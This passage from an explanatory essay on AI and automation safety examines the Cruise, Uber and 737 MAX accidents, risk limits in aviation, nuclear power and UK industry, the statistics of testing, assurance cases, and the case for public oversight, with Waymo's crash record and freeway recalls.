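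People outside the company also needed accurate information to respond to the failure. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Staff briefed several regulators that day, intending to let a 45-second video "speak for itself". Internet trouble disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Senior staff were focused on correcting press reports that blamed the Cruise car for the first collision and left out the Nissan. Cruise omitted the dragging from its one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, and included it only in the 30-day report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had learned of the car's second movement from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

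The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which had not interviewed the regulators, blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to them, and found no proof that staff had set out to mislead. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a more serious charge, giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes the agreement, under which Cruise paid $500,000 and prosecutors deferred the case. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding on intent, but even if that finding is right, regulators had to assess a car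 whose detailed logs Cruise held.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX accidents, which often come up in discussions of AI, involved conventional software. Engineers wrote its rules, and it learned nothing from data. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which altered its handling in some situations, and added a function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to compensate. MCAS used the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift, so when the reading was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on only one.

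On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX fell into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard, as ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. ENA (2022), Ethiopia's state news agency, reported the official finding that the left sensor had failed immediately after take-off. Its false data indicated that the nose was too high. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* describes how the pilots faced a series of alerts and warnings before MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second.

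Investigators disagreed about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane, and complained that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence for this. The cause hardly affects how MCAS should be judged, because sensors on the outside of an aircraft will sometimes break, and a bird strike on one of them should not be enough to make the system push the nose down.

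The certification failures began with assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise and counter a false MCAS command. Boeing needed these assumptions to assess how serious such a command would be, as American rules required. The Indonesian investigators examine them at length in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). They found that the assumptions were wrong and that reliance on one sensor had passed certification because of them, and they listed both findings among the contributing factors, which World of Aviation (2019) reprinted.

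The hazard in the Lion Air MAX crash was graded "major", according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Balduzzi and colleagues gave wrong landing guidance the same grade. Both grades assume that a watching pilot will catch the error. If that assumption is false, the grades are too low, and engineers apply weaker protections than the hazards require.

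The Lion Air crew had little chance of meeting the expectation. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS, and an alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS and planned to downplay the system, while oversight of it was fragmented. Better information was not enough. The NTSB points out that all MAX operators had received material on MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash.

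The two 737 MAX crashes are good evidence that automation can be deadly when it acts on a single unchecked sensor reading and relies on a person to correct its errors, and that a mature certification system can miss this. They are not evidence that learned software is dangerous, and they involved nothing resembling distribution shift, so counting them as AI accidents inflates the total. They also give some reason not to trust outside checks too readily, because the aircraft was certified even though engineers could read every rule in MCAS, which no one can do with a neural network.

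### Capability and intent

None of these systems needed to be intelligent to cause death or serious injury. Uber's software had no goal that Herzberg was obstructing, and MCAS followed a short set of rules and could not have had goals. The Cruise car did not conceal the woman beneath it, and the one false record in these cases came from a company's staff. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue their own goals or deceive their supervisors. That worry may be justified, but these accidents involved neither behavior.

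The systems in Tempe and San Francisco were not capable enough. A system that recognised a woman with a bicycle, or a leg under a bumper, would have done less harm, which suggests that progress in AI will remove many such failures, as Uber's later software illustrates. But even with a better classifier, the Volvo's own automatic braking would still have been switched off and the operator would still have had a phone. The operator might even have become more complacent, since people have less reason to watch a system that fails less often.

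People wrote the rules that discarded Herzberg's tracking history and delayed the brakes, so there is some reason to call these failures of ordinary software. But the rules can't be separated cleanly from the perception software. Uber suppressed emergency braking because it expected perception to report dangers that weren't there, and the loss of her tracking history mattered because the labels kept changing. In a physical system, the engineers who write the surrounding rules have to guess how the AI component will fail. Uber's engineers planned for false alarms but not for a real pedestrian with an unstable label.

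### Updates and identical copies

A careless driver endangers the people near one car, but a fault in driving software is present in every vehicle running that version. An update can introduce a fault to all of them within days.

On 23 March 2023, about six months before the San Francisco dragging, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus. The car had detected both halves of the bus as the bus pulled out, but then the rear half hid the front half. When the bus slowed, the software predicted that the hidden front was still moving forward and would pull the rear with it, so the car braked too late. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that April, traces the fault to a software release of 12 January. All 300 systems running the affected versions had the fault.

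The fault came from a software update, not from any change in the bus or the street. If a regulator had examined and approved the software in December, the approval would have covered a version without this fault, and the cars would have carried the fault for ten weeks before anyone was likely to notice. Updates are also the best remedy available. Cruise had a correction on every affected car two days after the collision, faster than any programme could retrain human drivers. Because updates can both fix faults and introduce new ones, approving a vehicle once tells a regulator little about how it will behave a year later.

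The fault behind the dragging was present before the incident. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (November 2023) covers 950 defective systems, with software dating back as far as October 2021. Cruise estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It based this estimate on historical driving data and simulation, and the wide range shows how uncertain it was. NHTSA was also looking into other reports of Cruise cars hitting pedestrians or encroaching on them in crosswalks.

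At that rate, a single car could run for its whole life without showing the defect. But a fleet of 950 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 47.5 million miles a year, and the fault would cause a dangerous collision somewhere between every eleven weeks and every two years. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total when the Nissan threw a woman into the path of one of them.

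## How much risk is accepted, and why testing alone cannot show it is met

The ISO and IEC definition of safety does not specify how much risk is tolerable, so it does not settle whether the collision rate that Cruise estimated for its software fault is too high. Aviation, nuclear power and British industry set their own limits decades ago with crashes, radiation releases and deaths at work in mind, and none of those limits depends on an estimate of the chance of extinction.

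### One in a billion

Engineers who design an airliner list its possible failure conditions, such as losing all hydraulic power or showing the pilots a false altitude, and grade each one by its effects. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives five grades, each with its own limit:

| Grade | Typical effects | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
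| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins or a heavier crew workload, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA counts two deaths as "multiple", so a catastrophe in this sense usually means the loss of one aircraft. The European standard, EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, has the same grades and the same limit for catastrophic failures.

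The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s Britain's aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. It reasoned that the systems of a new aircraft should do no worse, which allowed them one severe accident per 10 million hours between them. Checking that total would have meant analysing every system together, so the authority later assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

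10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

EASA acknowledges that the figure of 100 was "assumed, arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because the resulting safety has proved acceptable in service. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, and the FAA does not treat it as a target for a whole aircraft's accident rate.

Besides meeting the probability limit, a system must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The landing system in the invented crash would have broken this rule whatever its probability of failure, because one wrong output from one network brought the aircraft down.

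The ban on single failures covers only hazards graded catastrophic. When engineers grade a hazard "major" instead, as they did with the Lion Air 737 MAX, they raise the acceptable rate ten-thousandfold and allow the design to depend on one sensor. The grade may depend on pilots catching the error, and the FAA does not think it feasible to quantify pilots' mistakes. Its 2024 guidance follows an instruction from Congress that manufacturers should document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond.

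### Limits for reactors and workplaces

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares a reactor with the other dangers its neighbours face. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the history of two objectives that the commission adopted in 1986:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
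- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

If someone living near a nuclear reactor has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying in some other kind of accident, the reactor is allowed to add at most 1 in 2 million to that chance.

These risks depend on the site as well as the reactor. For the reactor alone, the NRC uses a simpler benchmark of less than one accident with severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation. A hundred reactors that just met this benchmark would average one such accident a century. Core damage does not always harm the public, because a containment building surrounds the reactor. The NRC has also used the objective that containment should fail in no more than a tenth of these accidents.

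In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that calculations of reactor risk were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and it later told its staff to state that the safety goals are "goals" and not limits. Under a new licensing framework called Part 53, applicants must use "comprehensive risk metrics" to show an appropriate level of safety, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), issued for comment in August, describes acceptable ways to develop those metrics.

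The accidents that prompted these numbers were large by ordinary standards but far from existential. In 1976 the NRC's advisory committee proposed that a serious reactor accident, meaning one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. The committee's trial goals of 1980 gave slightly more weight to a death in an accident that killed many people than to a death in a small one. One can therefore treat large accidents as disproportionately bad without any view about the survival of humanity.

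Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, divides risk into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable bands, as described in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* for sites with major accident hazards. HSE's guideline figures put the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk is 1 in a million per year for both.

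Risks in the middle band are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If a second sensor costs £10,000 and is expected to prevent £8,000 of harm, the operator should normally still fit it. An operator who has brought the risk to the public down to 1 in 20,000 therefore has to keep looking for cheap improvements.

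HSE developed the bands for nuclear power stations and then extended them to other industries. Respondents to its consultation on the wider version accepted the framework as universally applicable, according to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. An HSE document published by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, explains that the exact limits can still differ because people accept some hazards more readily than others. American regulators may be moving away from the British approach. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports a proposal to delete the similar phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from the radiation rules while keeping the exposure limits.

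### The rule of three

The obvious way to check whether a system meets a limit is to run it and count the failures. Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of λ failures per hour, and runs for n hours. The probability that it gets through without failing is e^(−λn). A high rate would make a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence that the rate is low. To find the 95 percent upper bound, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

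e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

This result is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 hours without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours. Showing that the rate is below one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. A thousand units running continuously would need 340 years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

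Even this assumes that testers notice every failure, that nobody changes the system, and that test conditions match those in use. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. If none of those trips killed anyone, the rule of three puts the upper bound at one death in about 17,000 trips, which would be far too high for city traffic. The trips also gave little evidence of how the software would handle a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, unless many of them had included similar situations.

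Two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, applied this reasoning to software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find bugs, but they found that this still requires far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If the versions fail independently, their small failure probabilities multiply into a tiny one, but Butler and Finelli argued that experiments could not establish independence at such low failure rates.

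In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an assessor believed beforehand. For an assessor who starts with no particular view of the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of running for a billion more is about one in a million. An assessor who started with strong confidence in the system could reach a stronger conclusion, but most of that confidence would not come from the tests.

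Cars are easier to test because people accept a much higher death rate on the roads. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

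Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, is close to the smaller figure of 275 million miles. It has analysed its crash record over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. However, 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths, whoever was at fault, because the national rate counts every death on the road. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million.

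Waymo's miles also come from many versions of its software and from places where it chose to operate, while the national figure includes drunk drivers on country roads. The same mileage gives firmer evidence about injuries, which are much more common than deaths, and Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But at 20 mph, 270 million miles takes about 13.5 million hours, less than half a percent of the 3 billion hours that testing against the airliner limit would require.

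### How conventional software gets approved

For decades, certifiers have approved airliner software without 3 billion hours of testing, because they do not rely on testing alone. Software does not wear out, and if it gives a wrong answer, the mistake was usually there from the start. EASA treats such mistakes as development errors and relies on "development assurance", planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code.

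Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who have long worked on critical systems, describe the usual process in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). Engineers first describe the system's surroundings and what it must do there. They list the hazards, write safety requirements to address them, and check that the requirements cover every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work and verify that the finished software meets the specification. Confidence comes mainly from understanding how the software behaves in every circumstance, with testing as one check among several.

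Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft that resulted from a failure of verification, the last step in the process. They trace the accidents to the earlier work on hazards and requirements, and give the 737 MAX as their example. This record shows that an argument from design can support more trust than testing alone could. Butler and Finelli's point still holds, though, because the record does not prove that any particular program fails less than once in a billion hours.

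That argument is much harder to make for a learned component. Nobody can describe how a runway looks in every light and weather precisely enough to write rules for recognizing it, so engineers train a network on examples instead. Reviewers can read every number in the network, but they cannot match those numbers to requirements or use them to work out what the network will do with an unfamiliar image. They have to test it from the outside, with random inputs or deliberate attempts to make it fail. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give very low confidence, and the rule of three explains much of the difficulty.

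Simulation can produce billions of test hours cheaply, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator. The network in the invented crash could have passed every test in a simulator whose designers had not thought to include a lit building site beside a wet runway.

### Guards and assurance cases

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, conclude that engineers should treat the learned component as an untrusted black box and design the rest of the system accordingly, instead of trying to make the component trustworthy. A separate program, called a guard, would check the component while it runs. This works best when checking an answer is easier than finding one. The cross-check missing from the invented landing could be a guard that compares the network's runway position with the aircraft's satellite position and a stored map. Engineers could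 write it as ordinary rules and verify it in the ordinary way. Nuclear plants use a similar idea when they check whether a reactor is within safe bounds using a few readings of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of its core.

A guard also reduces the testing needed to a feasible amount. Suppose the network gives dangerously wrong guidance once in 10,000 hours and the guard misses one such error in 100,000. If the guard's misses are independent of whatever misled the network, the two fail together once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without a failure would support the figure for the network, and 300,000 trials without a miss would support the figure for the guard. Both are feasible, but the guard would have to be exceptionally reliable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) sets out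 the "safety integrity levels" that engineers use to rate protective functions, and one miss in 100,000 is the most demanding end of the strictest level.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the network and the guard fail for unrelated reasons. A guard with its own camera would still be exposed to the same rain and lights as the network. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume independence, and that it is very hard to say how much safety a second, different component adds. Engineers would therefore have to test the guard in situations where the network actually fails, which are the hardest ones for them to collect.

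Guards also suit some tasks better than others. A runway is in a known place, so a map can help check the network, but no map shows where pedestrians are. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that perception is difficult to check without more AI, so the guard in a self-driving car may have to be a learned component too. There must also be a safe way to respond when the guard finds an error. An aircraft can usually abandon a landing and try again, but a car that brakes hard whenever its guard detects a possible error endangers the traffic behind it.

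The last part of the proposal is an assurance case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For the landing system, the top claim might be that wrong guidance will cause a crash less than once in a billion flight hours at a listed set of airports. Narrower claims about the network, the guard and the crew would support it, each with its own evidence. In the version Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, the narrower claims must together logically imply the one above them. Reviewers also record their doubts, called defeaters, and the developers must either answer each doubt or accept it as a remaining risk. One defeater for the landing system would be that the stored map might be wrong. Bad data in a runway database affected one of Daedalean's test flights in Florida.

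An assurance case should lead to separate judgements of how safe the system is and how confident the assessors are in that estimate. The people who write the case usually want the system approved, and Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers. Khlaaf and Myers West add that society has to decide how much risk it will tolerate before developers argue that their system is within the limit, because otherwise developers can choose a claim that their system already meets. They accuse AI companies of blurring these two steps.

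The proposal shifts much of the burden of proof to parts of the system that engineers can analyse, but the network remains unreliable. It is still an open question how much weight a regulator should give the resulting argument, including in EASA's proposals for AI.

### The comparison with human operators

Limits like these can seem perverse where people do the same job far less safely. If cars average 30 mph, the American road death rate is about one per 3 million hours of driving, roughly 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure on an airliner. A driverless car that killed people at a tenth of the human rate would still exceed that limit about thirtyfold, and a regulator who kept it off the road for that reason would let more people die.

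Khlaaf and Myers West, who write mainly about military AI, reject average human performance as a threshold. They argue that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people, so the ordinary methods for dangerous technology should apply even when a machine takes over human work. This is a good reason not to rely on an average alone. A fleet could match human drivers overall and still have a fault that no attentive driver would have, such as driving on with a woman trapped underneath. But if the fleet killed fewer people than human drivers do, the lives saved would still count, even if it killed people in unfamiliar ways.

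Another reply is that the number of deaths alone does not determine what risk is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. People seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains, and Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths in accidents started by a human driver. If a regulator adopted that factor, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would become 27.5 billion. The public may be entitled to such a preference, but a regulator who enforced it should admit that it could mean more deaths in total.

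Britain's aviation authority based the airliner limit on the accident rate of existing aircraft, asking that new systems not make it worse. The same method would give a much looser limit for roads, so the objection is a good reason not to hold cars to the airliner figure. But it doesn't count against having a limit, or against a duty like ALARP, which would still require a company whose cars were already safer than human drivers to correct a fault that it could fix with a cheap update. The objection has little force for airliners, because serious accidents are already so rare that even showing a new system to be no worse than the old ones would take more testing than anyone could do.

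## Why failures that kill a few people justify public oversight

A limit on risk has no effect unless somebody enforces it, but the enforcer doesn't have to be the state. Manufacturers could set their own limits, airlines could refuse to buy a landing system they doubt is safe, and victims could sue. Public oversight overrides some of these private decisions, so it needs a justification. There are several, and they support different kinds of checks.

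### Harm to others

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society may coerce its adult members only to prevent harm to others, and he counted "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public as grounds for intervention. By this standard, a company whose landing system endangers passengers cannot claim that the system is a private matter, and a regulator may act before there is a crash.

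Mill also warned that harm to others does not always justify interference. A candidate who wins a competitive examination harms the losers, but few people think the state should prevent it. Mill's principle is a good answer to the objection that the state has no right to inspect a runway network, but it doesn't settle whether the inspection is worth its cost.

### Risk without consent

Mill thought that adults may take risks with their own lives. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and harm is possible but not certain, he argued, an official should warn them and then let them decide. The passengers in the invented crash chose to fly and knew that aircraft sometimes crash, but nobody warned them about the network. People on the ground, such as the family under the approach path or Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, had no choice.

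Consent can't be a strict requirement, though, because every car journey puts strangers at some risk and no driver could ask them all for permission. Most people accept this because they also drive or ride, so the risks and benefits are roughly mutual. They are less mutual when a company collects the fares from driverless taxis and a road worker who never uses them bears part of the risk. But the worker may still benefit if the taxis replace worse drivers.

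Since nobody can collect everyone's consent, the next best thing is a decision by an authority that people can vote out, petition or take to court. This is a reason for such an authority, rather than the company, to decide how much risk is acceptable, though it doesn't justify any particular limit.

### People who cannot judge the system

People often rely on a seller's reputation when they buy things they don't understand, but reputation is a poor guide when failures are rare and deadly. If an airline flew 100,000 hours a year with a landing system that caused one crash every 10 million hours, it would have about one such crash a century. For decades, its record would probably look the same as that of a much safer airline.

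Driverless taxis crash often enough to provide data, but outsiders have trouble using it. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. Companies must report their automated vehicles' crashes to the federal government, but not the miles those vehicles drive. Only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

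The researchers also had to clean the crash reports, removing hundreds of duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes or did not happen on public roads. They judged that a person would probably have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. A company can also omit the most important facts, as Cruise did when it left the dragging out of its first reports.

Requiring companies to report mileage would inform the public and cost the companies little. This would help people choose between taxi companies, but pedestrians have to cross the same streets whatever the figures are. Where people cannot act on the information themselves, an authority with the power to stop the vehicles has to act for them.

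### Costs that fall on outsiders

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire left about a third of San Francisco without electricity, and Waymo's taxis stopped in junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text message in which the mayor told Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages and 31 unanswered calls from the city's emergency department. One staff member spent 53 minutes on Waymo's line for responders, mostly on hold.

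The department's director, Mary Ellen Carroll, later told a public hearing that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. The day before the hearing, a stationary Waymo in Austin forced an ambulance to reverse and take another route to a mass shooting.

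Economists call such harms externalities. The company that causes them does not bear them, so it has too little reason to prevent them. Certification is not the only remedy. The city could bill Waymo for staff time, for example. Billing works poorly when a car blocks a fire engine, because a few minutes' delay may cause a death without anyone being able to prove it. In that case it makes more sense to require in advance that the cars can clear a junction when the signals fail, and that somebody answers the phone.

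Outsiders can also benefit without paying Waymo, as a pedestrian does when a careful robotaxi avoids hitting them. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that robotaxis impose burdens on other road users that human drivers do not, but acknowledged that the benefits may be greater.

### Why suing afterwards is not enough

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, so perhaps liability could replace regulation. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine which is better: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

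Companies often know more about their technology than regulators do, which is a reason to rely on liability. Waymo's engineers, for example, understand their software better than any official does. The threat of damages leaves them free to choose the best precautions, whereas an official who wrote detailed rules for neural networks might require the wrong ones. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because regulators have to inspect safe and unsafe companies alike, while courts act only after an accident.

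The case for regulation is stronger when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets sells the network in the invented crash, and the crash would do $2 billion of harm. An improvement that costs $10 million and cuts the chance of the crash by one percentage point would be worth making, because it would reduce the expected harm by $20 million. But the company cannot lose more than its $50 million, so the improvement would reduce its own expected loss by only $500,000, and it has no financial reason to spend the $10 million.

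Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, since an insurer with more to lose would want the improvement, but requiring companies to insure is already a public intervention. The gap is much smaller for companies that could pay very large damages, such as Boeing and Waymo's parent company, Alphabet.

Even a rich company may escape a suit, because a victim has to show what went wrong, and much of the evidence about an AI component is in logs and training data that the company holds. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither liability nor regulation is always better, because regulators lack information and injurers can avoid paying part of the damages, and that society generally gains from using both. Shavell also concluded that the state ought to constrain activities directly when they involve significant hazards to health or the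 environment. In this analysis, the number of possible victims matters mainly because it affects the size of the damages, and a single airliner crash is enough to bankrupt a small company.

### The value of a lower failure rate

Extensive public oversight would be hard to justify if it saved very few lives. A hypothetical fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year with 150 people aboard, would fly 15 million hours a year. Suppose every aircraft uses the same AI component for landing, and each dangerous failure destroys an aircraft and kills everyone in it. At one failure per 10 million flight hours, the fleet would lose an average of 1.5 aircraft and 225 people a year. At one failure per billion hours, the certifiers' limit for catastrophic failures, it would lose an aircraft about every 67 years, or an average of 2.25 people a year.

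American transport officials compare lives saved with money using the "value of a statistical life", which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure for analyses with 2025 as their base year. The 222.75 lives saved each year by the lower failure rate are then worth about $3.16 billion, or about $1.40 per passenger for each hour in the air.

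The cost of certification, like the fleet, is hypothetical. If the manufacturer spends $500 million on evidence over ten years, and inspections, reports and the approval of updates cost another $100 million a year, the total is $150 million a year. The benefit is about 21 times as large, so certification would break even if it achieved only about 5 percent of the improvement.

The same arithmetic can also show when to stop:

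| Improvement in the failure rate per hour | Lives saved a year | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 202.5 | $2.88 billion |
| From 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 20.25 | $288 million |
| From 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 billion | 2.025 | $29 million |

If every tenfold improvement cost $150 million a year, the step to one in 10 billion would not be worth taking. The benefit also depends on fleet size. Ten aircraft that together fly 30,000 hours a year would gain only about $6 million a year from cutting the risk from one in 10 million to one in a billion, so on these figures the full programme would not be worth its cost unless the fleet was going to grow.

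The calculation overstates the benefit of oversight by attributing the whole improvement to it. A fleet that crashed every eight months would soon lose its passengers, and the manufacturer would try to fix the fault without being ordered to. Testing also cannot confirm a rate of one in a billion, so the money would partly buy an argument about the design whose strength is uncertain. However, the calculation understates the benefit by leaving out the aircraft and anyone on the ground. With a margin of 21 to 1, these corrections would have to be very large to reverse the result for the big fleet.

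### Delay and the Waymo record

Oversight can also lead to deaths by keeping a safer technology off the road. The best evidence for this worry comes from Waymo, which compared its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the human drivers' 3.77, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. At these rates, if a regulator's delay meant that people drove 100 million miles that Waymo's cars would otherwise have driven, there would be about 310 more injury crashes. Waymo also cites a RAND study in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

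The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that others can check, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently found nearly the same thing. The institute's researchers calculated that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars.

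Automatic emergency braking can explain only a small part of the difference in crash rates between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the comparison mostly shows the value of such braking, because average human drivers include distracted people and people in old cars. But by Waymo's account, automatic braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one in front, and these are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would remove roughly an eighth of the total. A more serious limitation is that the comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to include them. Waymo has also driven too few miles in total to compare deaths separately.

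Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones on freeways. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, they drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its software either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and had new software on all the driverless ones by 29 June. By then it had already begun returning to freeways.

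The cars kept entering closed lanes. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every other state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted that an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective measures had not prevented the November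 incidents.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It had already fixed the junction problem but was still working on closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA is also asking whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

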